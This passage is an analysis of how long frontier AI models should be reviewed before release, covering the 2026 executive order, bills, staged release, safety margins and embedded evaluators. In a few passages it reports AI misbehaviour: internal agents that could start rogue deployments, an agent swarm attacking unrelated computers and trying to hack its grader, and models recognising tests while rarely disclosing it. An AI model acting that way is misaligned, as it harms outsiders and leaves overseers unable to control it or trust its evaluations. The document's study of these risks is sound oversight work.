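The order told agencies to work out the specifics within 60 days, by 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

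In October Conner listed open questions about the framework, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI is a foreign government body to the US, so such a restriction could end the few days of pre-release access shown for it in the table above.

Outsiders also can't check how the government chooses the models and the partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, assess the standards independently. The paper acknowledges that this would add time but considers the delay manageable because the centres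 already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. It doesn't estimate how many of the 30 days this would use.

### Bills in Congress and state law

Before the order, the main federal arrangement was a pair of agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include other leading developers.

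The same briefing mentions two proposals in Congress that could go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would make pre-release evaluation mandatory for certain models. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. The briefing doesn't give a number of days for either proposal. It warns that the review under the executive order may be too short to identify some risks, and it leaves Congress to consider whether testing should stay voluntary.

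Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. A developer that releases four models in a year could meet this requirement with one audit, which might come months after any of the releases.

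## The case for longer guaranteed windows and the case for short ones

Supporters of longer reviews want every developer to guarantee reviewers a minimum number of days. Their opponents want a low maximum or no fixed period. In May 2026, the two sides fought over one number in a draft of President Trump's executive order.

### The argument over 90, 30 and 14 days

The White House drafted the order after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company limited its release. On 20 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that developers would voluntarily share such models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described the same provision as "up to 90 days", which makes 90 days a maximum rather than a minimum. BGR's analysis also treats it as a maximum,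 so the two camps were probably arguing over a maximum.

Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated they favoured the voluntary system, but others wanted more than that. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. More than 60 supporters of Donald Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute has a stake in the answer, and support for testing is weak evidence of how long voters think it should take.

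Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony, after David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called him to oppose it. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI czar until March, and Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies develop competing models. "We're leading China," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks had warned him that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

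Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the plan "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. An industry source made the more practical objection that if the government had a model for up to 90 days before release, the developer might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

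Twelve days later Trump signed an order with a maximum of 30 days. Two officials cited in the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news story, said senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the length of access was the only substantive difference between the two versions. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. In a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks called the new limit a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

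The shorter period addresses Sacks's worry about delay but not his worry about licensing. The leaked 90-day draft, quoted by Gizmodo, already disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. If that didn't reassure him in May, it's hard to see why it should have in June. A later administration could make a 30-day review mandatory as easily as a 90-day one.

How much a 30-day window would delay a release depends on when the developer has a version worth testing. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-5 28 days before launch, so a 30-day window would have delayed that release by about two days. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before launch, so the same window would have meant an 18-day delay unless Anthropic had handed over an earlier version. A long window therefore causes little delay if reviewers accept a model that is still changing, and more if they insist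 on the finished one.

A 90-day review would have been much harder to fit between releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and, 73 days later, Opus 4.6. To keep that schedule, a 90-day review of Opus 4.6 would have had to begin before Opus 4.5 was released. Sacks understood the signed order to exempt incremental updates like these and to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability.

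BGR attributes the 14-day proposal only to some industry officials, so their reasons for that number are hard to assess. The 90-day figure also had no obvious advocate, since the supporters of testing whom Kahn quotes defend government review in general. NDTV calls the 30-day window a compromise, and the number seems to have come more from bargaining than from an estimate of how long tests take.

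Politicians and executives have since proposed other periods. Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would require government testing of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. Developers that fail to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

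Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a different wait, of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks called that plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit.

| Proposal | Length | Effect of the number |
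|---|---|---|
| Some industry officials | 14 days | Caps the government's access before release |
| Warner's bill | 21 days | Guarantees the government access before release |
| Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | Caps the government's access before release to trusted partners |
| Draft of the order | 90 days | Caps the government's access before release, in most accounts |
| Amodei's plan | 60 to 90 days | Delays the use of a new model to build the next |

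Of the proposals for review before release, only Warner's clearly guarantees a minimum period. Its 21 days include 15 weekdays, fewer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

### The case for a longer guaranteed window

Supporters of a guaranteed minimum can argue from four premises:

1. Designing, debugging and running good tests takes weeks.
2. A developer that controls access to the model can squeeze the reviewer.
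3. Some releases cannot be undone, so the harm from a missed danger may be permanent.
4. If every developer must wait the same minimum time, none of them gains by rushing the review.

They conclude that reviewers should have a fixed number of days with the model, whatever launch date the developer has in mind.

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed case about how long tests take. They argue that reviewers can often find only obvious vulnerabilities in one to three weeks. Reviewers can run public benchmarks and reuse known prompts in that time, but they usually can't design a new method, adapt an old one, build a scaffold for the model or rerun a test that failed. With more time, they can repeat tests often enough to separate real results from chance. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so developers can benefit too.

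Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, agree. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests, and that uplift studies are hard to fit in before release because they need human participants. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman points to outside evaluators who struggled to reach conclusions in the time they had. He doesn't name them, but Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 fits the description.

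Opponents can reply that much of this work doesn't require the new model. Reviewers can build and debug their tests on its predecessor before it arrives, and extra staff can replace some of the extra days. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that during a long window of 20 business days, the model may change so much that the reviewers' results no longer describe the version customers get.

The reply works well for familiar tests but less well for a model that recognises when it is being tested. O'Brien reports that UK AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who prepare on the old model can't be sure which clues the new one will detect. But O'Brien calls for deeper access to the model as well as more time.

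*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Developers usually grant access to this information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A reviewer who asks for four weeks and gets one therefore has no common rule to appeal to. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

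But a guaranteed number of days would remove only one of the developer's means of pressure. The developer could still supply an early checkpoint, limit how many requests the reviewer can send, or withhold its own test results. It may also have good reasons for restricting access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model or examine its safeguards learn things that would help attackers if leaked, and that preventing leaks takes staff time.

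Governments also have much more power than small evaluators. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. When the reviewer has that much power, the developer may be the one who needs protection, and a maximum review period provides some. A guaranteed minimum makes more sense for organisations such as Apollo and METR, which depend on the developer's cooperation.

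The argument that releases are irreversible is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who have a copy can keep it, remove its safeguards and train it further, even if the developer later regrets the release. Opponents can answer that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. Claude Fable 5, for example, returned with tighter safeguards after the bypass.

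Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who used it to steal a hospital's records still has them. But a longer review wouldn't necessarily prevent such permanent harm. If three more weeks of tests would miss the same danger, releasing the model three weeks later would be just as risky.

Supporters of a minimum window argue that competition pushes developers to rush testing. Charnock and colleagues list convenience for release deadlines as a benefit of a short window, but supporters of a minimum see this as the problem. Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day. The market is worth 10 units to whichever launches first, or 5 to each if they launch together. A full review is worth 4 units to a developer because it prevents costly failures.

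Suppose two rival developers each choose whether to allow a full review or rush it. If both allow a full review, each gets a benefit of 9. If only one rushes, it gets 10 and its rival gets 4. If both rush, each gets 5. Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither could rush. A guaranteed minimum review period would stop both from rushing, so each would get 9.

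It would do so only if it bound both developers. Under a voluntary framework, a developer that opts out gains the 10 units, and the rule may not cover a foreign rival. Developers could also race at an earlier stage by cutting their internal tests or giving reviewers an unfinished model. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. Warner's minimum fine is $36.5 million for a full year of sales, which a company earning billions of dollars might choose to pay, though the bill allows larger fines.

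### The case for a short window

Supporters of short reviews can also argue from four premises:

1. Most later discoveries come from use at scale, which no laboratory test reproduces.
2. Delay keeps useful and defensive tools from people.
3. Rivals abroad and open-weight developers do not wait.
4. A long review can become a licensing regime that favours large firms.

They conclude that any review should be brief and should end on a known date, with the developer free to release the model afterwards.

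The argument about use at scale played little part in the dispute over the order. The objections that Kahn and Axios report concern regulation, China and the government's role, not the limits of testing. People who want more outside scrutiny make a better case for the argument. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and software, and users change their behaviour. They want continuous monitoring, with new reviews after major changes or serious incidents. O'Brien also argues that monitoring after release matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

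A few more weeks of testing might add little if a dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose it appears once in 10 million ordinary conversations. Reviewers who hold 20,000 conversations a day for 20 days have about a 4% chance of seeing it, and doubling the window raises the chance to about 8%. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce the behaviour about ten times on its first day.

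But reviewers can search for weaknesses deliberately instead of holding ordinary conversations with a model, and an expert who suspects a particular weakness may find it in an afternoon. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch were trying to do so, unlike customers who come across a problem by chance. Reviewers with the same aim might have found the problem before launch, so a discovery made after release doesn't prove that it could only have been made then.

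Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's guide, warns that the order's 30-day window could delay new capabilities for businesses that compete by adopting them early. The case against delay is stronger for defensive tools, because operators of critical infrastructure may have to wait up to 30 days longer for a model that could find flaws in their own systems.

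Bearman answers that the government should use the model for defence during the review. His colleague Jam Kraprayoon doubts that access alone makes defenders safer, since many of the organisations that most need help, such as hospitals, have tight budgets and small security teams. If a hospital needs months to put a model to use, a few weeks of review add only a little to its wait. The review also delays attackers who would have used the same model.

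Trump and Sacks both cited China to justify their opposition. According to Kahn, Sacks believes that the United States may be in an existential race and that regulation will make it fall behind. Once a foreign developer has released an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, holding back an American model with the same ability does much less to keep that ability from attackers, while American customers still have to wait for the model.

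A review before public release needn't slow research, however. While reviewers test the new model, the developer can use it internally and start training its successor, so the United States could lose some sales without losing its technical lead. Amodei's plan would affect the race more directly, because it restricts the use of a new model in developing the next one. Chinese developers may also face delays. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* likens American plans for testing to China's approach, but the comparison is of little help without figures for how long each country's reviews take.

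Some in the White House shared industry's fear of licensing. After Hassett suggested a system like drug approval, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes resistance from the technology industry. A large company can afford to pay staff to deal with reviewers and to keep a finished model off the market for a month, but a start-up that is running out of money may not be able to.

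The companies' positions in May partly fit this suspicion, since Anthropic and OpenAI supported the review while Musk and Zuckerberg, who were developing rival models, opposed it. But neither Musk nor Zuckerberg runs a small firm. Anthropic had already chosen to limit the release of Mythos, so a review would have burdened it less than usual.

Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make government testing mandatory only for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Few start-ups could afford to train a model above a high threshold, though a low one would cover more of them.

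The best reply to the fear of licensing is that officials can control releases without a formal review, perhaps more arbitrarily than with one. Kahn notes that the government gave less attention to OpenAI widening access to GPT-5.5 than to Anthropic's plans for Mythos, although OpenAI and UK AISI found the two models almost equally capable in tests. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico story that by late June, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

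A public rule with a firm end date would give companies some protection against that kind of treatment. The executive order offers less because its framework is still unpublished.

### Four factual questions

Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who distrusts any government control over software releases might oppose a guaranteed review even if it caught real dangers. Most of the rest depends on four questions of fact:

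1. How much capability do people add to a model, or discover in it, after release? If the amount is small, a careful test before launch remains a good guide to what the model can do. If it is large, even an accurate test result soon becomes out of date.
2. Would more days of testing have found it, or did the discovery depend on a technique that nobody had invented yet?
3. What do deadlines do to a reviewer's judgement? A deadline may lead reviewers to approve something they would otherwise have questioned, or it may only make them finish sooner. Drug regulators have worked to deadlines for decades, so their record provides some evidence.
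4. What does delay cost, and who pays? A month without a slightly better writing assistant costs most people very little. A month without a tool that finds flaws in hospital software could cost much more, especially if attackers already have something similar.

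## The case for repeated tests, safety margins and staged release

A third group thinks a single pre-release test is the wrong method, however long it lasts, because a model's abilities keep changing before and after release. Supporters of long and short reviews mostly argue about the length of that one test. Before release, the developer keeps training the model and may already be using it for its own work. After release, people fine-tune it and build new scaffolds for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore covers whole companies instead of individual models, and METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of the companies' release schedules.

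People who hold this view rely on some mix of safety margins, scheduled retests, staged release and continuous access for outside evaluators.

### Safety margins

A test result describes the model on the day of the test, but people will go on using the model, and improving it, for months afterwards. A safety margin allows for that. The reviewer decides what score would be dangerous, estimates how far the score could rise before the next test, and sets the alarm that much lower:

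$$A = D - gT - e$$

Here $A$ is the alarm score, $D$ is the dangerous score, $g$ is the expected gain per month, and $T$ is the number of months until someone can act on a new result. The last term, $e$, allows for measurement error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model that scored 80 on a hacking test would be dangerous. Reviewers expect scores to rise by 2 points a month, plan to test again in six months, and allow 3 points for error. They set the alarm at 80 − 12 − 3 = 65. A model that scores 70 isn't dangerous today, but it sets off the alarm because it would probably reach 82 by the next test. The developer would have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or agree to an earlier retest.

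With a retest after three months, the alarm rises to 71 and the same model passes. But if the retest and the response to it take another month, reviewers have to allow for four months of gains, so the alarm falls to 69 and the model fails again. A slower review needs a larger margin, so the length of a review matters even to people who don't want to rely on a single review.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary safety framework, had a rule of this kind. It allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter safeguards.

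The main objection to a margin is that nobody knows the right value of $g$. In a write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly post-training enhancements improve a fixed model's capabilities. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, especially on how well different enhancements combine. Two techniques that each add 5 points might add 10 together, or only 6 if they fix the same weakness. Gains may also arrive unevenly, and a margin based on a monthly average gives little protection against a new technique that adds 15 points in a week.

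However, a reviewer who uses no margin is also forecasting that the score won't rise at all. That forecast is almost certainly too low, while reviewers can correct a rough margin after each retest. This argument works for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but not for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies after a bad retest. Its margin would have to cover everything people will ever add to the model, and few capable models would pass.

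Even a well-placed warning threshold is useful only if people agree that it has been crossed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. At the invented rate of 2 points a month, a delay that long would use up about 7 points of margin.

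### Retest triggers

A safety margin covers only the period until the next test, so a developer also needs a rule for when to test again. The first company frameworks tied retests to training computation, progress over time or both. They measured computation as "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

Anthropic's early rule called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The rule therefore covered models that had become larger or better trained, as well as unchanged models that people had learned to use better. Google DeepMind and OpenAI started with similar rules but different thresholds, and all three companies later relied more on the calendar or on judgement.

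| Company | Early trigger | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation | Risk reports every three to six months (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular tests, more often if progress outruns the safety buffer (2025) |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Assessment of new or changed deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold (2025) |

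OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers some agents that only its own staff use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the source for the interval between Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps these reports and includes rules on external reviewers' timing and access.

A fixed interval becomes less safe if progress speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

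If the monthly gain in the example doubled to 4 points, the alarm for a six-month interval would fall from 65 to 53. Reviewers could keep it at 65 by testing every three months. But METR measured progress from one model to the next, and the gains people add to an existing model may not have sped up by the same amount.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in its *Advanced AI Framework* that would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and perhaps more often if progress accelerates. The reports would cover every model a developer offers to customers and any substantially riskier models it uses only internally.

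A harder objection is that a company applying its own framework decides whether it has met its own trigger. Mowshowitz complains that version 3 of Anthropic's policy contains only soft commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but points out that reports under the policy still rely largely on what the company says about itself. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

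Legislation could make the commitments enforceable. Under one option in Anthropic's June proposal, a government agency could act if a developer failed to publish a report, or if the independent evaluator had too little time or access. The agency's remedies could include fines, a ban on deploying further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A retest after release achieves little unless the developer acts on it voluntarily or somebody has the power to limit a model already in use. The proposal also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as making it go to court for each remedy.

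Like the EU's Code of Practice, the clause requires that the evaluator have enough time but doesn't set a number of days. The agency would judge afterwards whether the time was sufficient, so a developer couldn't know in advance how much to allow.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few selected users, fixes as many of the problems they find as it can, and then gives more people access. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6. When a model can find that many flaws, releasing it to defenders first gives them a chance to repair their software before attackers have the same tool.

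Staged release also partly answers the argument that only use at scale reveals rare behaviour. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a behaviour appears once in 10 million conversations, and reviewers have a 4% chance of seeing it. Trusted partners who hold 100,000 conversations a day for 30 days would have a 26% chance. A second stage with a million conversations a day would raise the chance to about 95% within another 30 days. By then the behaviour would probably have occurred only a few times, fewer than on the first day of a full launch.

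These figures assume that early users resemble later ones, but often they don't. Developers choose partners they trust, so a partner stage reveals little about what criminals will try. Partners may also get a different product. For example, the partners who had the model behind Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards couldn't have discovered how weak the public version's safeguards were. To test those safeguards, Anthropic would have needed early users who tried to break the public version, as the Amazon researchers later did.

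Another objection is that staged release disadvantages those who don't get early access. A bank with early access can fix its systems while a small hospital waits, and a business that gets the model late may lose customers to one that got it early. Somebody also has to decide when to widen access, and the White House reportedly overruled Anthropic on this for Mythos. If a stage has no end date, the restriction can last indefinitely without anyone formally deciding that it should.

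Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for each step, such as 30 days without a serious incident. Staged release would still need a deadline for reviewing the decision if the conditions aren't met. But it makes mistakes less harmful, because a developer can withdraw access from 50 partners more easily than from 50 million customers. Open-weight models don't have this advantage, since if one partner leaks the files, the developer can't withdraw them.

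### The argument from internal use

A developer's staff usually use a new model before outsiders do, and METR argues that this period carries its own risks. For its risk report, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

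METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means to start one, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments very hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change substantially over the following months.

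A later incident showed that agents can harm outsiders without any customer misusing them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

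A review before public release would often come too late to prevent harm from a company's internal use of a model. A longer review could even increase the risk, because the company would spend longer using a powerful model that few outsiders have examined. Someone worried mainly about internal use would want the model tested before the company starts using it.

Public release may well be much more dangerous than internal use when the risk is hacking or biological weapons, since it gives the model to millions of people, some of whom want to do harm. This argument is less convincing for the automation of AI research, where the company itself is the most important user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump at Mythos. That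 interpretation no longer fitted the data once METR included the internal models.

### Evaluators inside the company

If the danger begins before release and continues after it, outside evaluators need continuous access. Amodei's September essay proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

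On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can see that information and publish a conclusion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

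METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows what reviewers can learn with more time and deeper access. According to Lorica, a small team worked for 11 weeks between August and October, reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The 11 weeks contained 55 weekdays, compared with at most 15 for the METR reviews in the table of documented windows. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A reviewer who could only send prompts to a finished model could not have measured this.

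Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks altogether. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, whereas METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also has social ties to AI companies. It refuses their cash but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a financial dependence because the companies sell model use.

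In its earlier study of four companies, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its private information. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which answer some of the criticism by barring vetoes. METR has also used its freedom to question publicly whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. The reported terms make it harder for Anthropic to hide a danger, but they give METR no power to hold back a model, so Anthropic still decides how to respond.

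Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models generally. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

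The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. People could easily mistake this wait for a review window, but its aim is to prevent a cycle in which companies immediately use each model to build a stronger one. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

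Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 March. A 60-day wait would prevent the company from using the model to build its successor until 30 April, but on its own would not stop it from selling the model to the public on 15 March. If the only rule were a 30-day review before public release, the company could not sell the model until 31 March but could use it to build the next one from the first day. A government worried about the dangers of both internal use and public release would need both rules.

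The wait could still give evaluators time. METR's 11-week study would fit into 90 days, but not 60. Evaluators would need access from the start to use the full period, which is one reason to have them inside the company already. They would also have to check that the company was obeying the rule, and Amodei's September essay calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment.

Checking compliance would be difficult because companies use AI in their research in many ways. Amodei, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), describes a spectrum from writing code that filters data to building a successor without human help. Legislators would have to specify which uses are forbidden during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, unless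 the law compared each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on improving the abilities of later models. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, that is enough time for automated tests and some manual elicitation, but not for full red teaming. Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

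Amodei defends the size of these steps by pointing to the competition. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström, who wants the companies to stop, replies that the 14-day wait achieves almost nothing. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

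By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make their models safer. His proposed law could therefore provide roughly the lower half of that range, while Anthropic's voluntary version would provide less than a quarter of the one-year minimum. Both estimates are probably too high, because a company can use its own staff and older models to keep working on the next model during each wait.

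## How much capability is added after release

After a model is released, people can build better scaffolds for it, pay for longer runs or fine-tune it. Researchers measure how much each of these adds by keeping the underlying model fixed, changing one thing and rerunning the same tasks. Most of these studies compare two set-ups at about the same time. Very few follow one model through the months after its release, so readers usually have to infer the timing of a gain from release and publication dates.

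### Gains expressed as extra training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare different enhancements. An extra 5 points on a mathematics test may be harder to gain than an extra 5 on a trivia quiz, so they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the number of times more training computation a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

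1. Train a model with an amount of computation $C$ and record its score.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score.
3. Estimate $C'$, the amount of training that would bring a model without the enhancement up to the new score.
4. Divide one by the other:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. With these tools, it beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Since Toolformer did better than GPT-3, its improvement on these questions was equivalent to increasing the original model's training computation more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning used only about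 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

The same tools helped much less on other tasks. On a different set of questions, Toolformer beat a model with about 7 times its training. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though one of its tools was a translator. The comparison with GPT-3 is also rough, because the two models come from different families and so differ in more than the amount of training.

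Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues could measure improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and changes to the prompt needed no training. The computation used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000, which many companies could afford. But some enhancements are expensive to use. In one case, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second, specially trained model picked the best, which made each answer about 200 times as costly.

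A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark it was measured on. Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, gained the equivalent of more than 67 times the training on a hard mathematics benchmark, but less than 9 times on an easier one. A large figure can also mean that extra training does little for that benchmark, so any other improvement looks large by comparison. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that researchers may pick benchmarks that favor their own techniques. When they repeated their estimate for prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, using newer models, the gains were smaller.

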